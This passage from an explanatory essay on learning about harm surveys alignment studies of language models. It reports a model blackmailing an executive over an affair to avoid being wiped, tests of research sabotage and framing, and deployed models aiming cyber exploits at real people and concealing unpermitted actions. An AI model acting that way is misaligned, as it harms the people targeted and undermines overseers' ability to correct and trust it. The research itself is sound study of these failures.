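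The advantage of good examples also lasted through fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs chose wrongly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, it scored two to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability. Good examples in pretraining also did not protect models from spreading misbehaviour when they were later trained on harmful examples. The models were small, the questions had only two possible answers, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once.

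Neither study tested a learner that had never read about harm. With the AI stories removed, the training data still included many accounts of people hurting each other. Even the documents about good conduct often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explains why it rejects it. The results show that a model does not need to read about AIs doing harm to choose better, but not that it could manage without any description of harm. A text probably could not warn anyone about poison without mentioning what poison does.

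### From knowing to refraining

A language model can identify an act as wrong and still do it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked on this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In one of their tests, an AI with access to a company's email finds out that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the AI. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In one example, the model wrote that this "could be considered blackmail" but decided that its mission justified it. The executive was fictional, so nobody was harmed.

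The researchers suspected that their safety training had not covered this kind of situation, and that the model therefore acted as pretraining had led it to expect an AI to act in a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 did behave worse in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. It may have learned from science fiction how such stories usually go.

They first trained the model on thousands of examples of an AI behaving properly when faced with similar temptations. This lowered misconduct only a little. They then rewrote the training responses so that the AI also explained its values and reasons. Finally, they tried conversations in which a person faces a difficult ethical choice and the AI gives advice, without facing any temptation itself. The table shows average misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

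| Training material | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists them and gives better reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises people on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice matched the result of training on the largest set of temptations, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved behaviour more on a separate, automated check for many kinds of misconduct. Training directly on the temptations lowered the test score but did little to improve behaviour on that check, so a developer who relied on the test alone could have thought the model was safer than it was.

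In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and act. Without that revision, misconduct fell only to 19%, so the subject of the conversations was not enough by itself. The researchers conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better helps, though the revisions may also have improved the answers in other ways.

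The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With the most successful mixture, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. They included the characters' thoughts, so a reader could see why the characters behaved well, which a record of good conduct usually doesn't show. The researchers do not know which features of the stories mattered, and any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

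What a model reads first can also change what it learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about different sets of principles before fine-tuning them. Two models could then end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. Similarly, people who heard different rules about two barns drew opposite conclusions about a third. Examples of good conduct usually fit several principles, and a prior helps determine which one the learner infers.

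These experiments are evidence against the motivation claim for machines. The models became much more likely to refrain after reading reasons and stories, and nobody suffered while they learned. But the tests measured only whether models refrained in situations researchers had thought of. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating, and that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour their tests miss.

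Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved outside staged tests, directing cyber exploits at real people and systems and trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, partly to anticipate how training will affect their behaviour. The team worries that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because newer models can do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

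Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods outperformed those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

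These successes are compatible with the incidents Lindsey reports. The ten problems already had public tests, so the agents knew what to fix. Training can carry over from one example of deception to another and still fail when a model meets a kind of harm nobody tested. Kutasov and colleagues found the same weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on temptations like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model to benefit from their newer methods.

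Children show a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases, as when they understood a fable about beavers but did not apply its moral to sharing prizes. A parent can often notice a child's mistake and explain again, but a company may release a model to millions of people before anyone finds a situation where its training fails.

### Whether others paid for the knowledge

Someone who believes harm is necessary for learning can object that a language model only appears to learn without it. Labels warn people not to drink weedkiller partly because people have been poisoned. The 4chan posts that made toxicity easier to remove attacked real people. On this view, the model has avoided causing harm only because others caused or suffered it first and left a record.

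The objection does not affect the knowledge claim, which is about whether a learner must cause harm itself. A model can learn about weedkiller from a label without poisoning anyone, even though what it learns depends on earlier victims.

The objection is stronger if the question is whether someone had to be harmed before anyone could know what is harmful. Doctors learned that honey is dangerous for babies only because some babies got sick. But not all knowledge of harm requires a victim. Chemists can infer some dangers from safe experiments. The characters robbed and murdered in the text adventures were fictional, and the documents about well-behaved AIs were invented too.

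As the objector can point out, the people who wrote the games, and those whose writing trained the models that invented the documents, probably already knew what suffering was. It does not follow that somebody had to wrong somebody else. A person who eats a poisonous berry by mistake can warn everyone in the village, and nobody has harmed another person. So even if a community cannot learn about harm without suffering some, its members need not learn about it by harming one another.

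Training a new model on records of past harm does not require new victims. Copying an old accident report does not cause a second accident, and developers can train any number of models on one report. Records of abuse carry more risk, because a model trained on abusive posts may repeat them to someone. The people in those posts may also object to this use of what happened to them, even if the training does them no further harm. Developers can avoid some of these problems by using invented examples, as long as those examples describe the harm accurately.

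Text is least helpful with harms that have never happened, because there are no victims to write about. The invented pool rule suggests that a model can work out when a new rule should give way, so it may also be able to work out that a new act is dangerous. If it can't, someone may have to be hurt before models learn to avoid the act. Researchers discovered the threat to Kyle in a staged test, so they could train against blackmail before it harmed anyone. The cyber exploits that Lindsey describes were aimed at real people and systems. If developers train later models on records of those incidents, those models will learn from harm that earlier ones attempted and, in some cases, may have caused.
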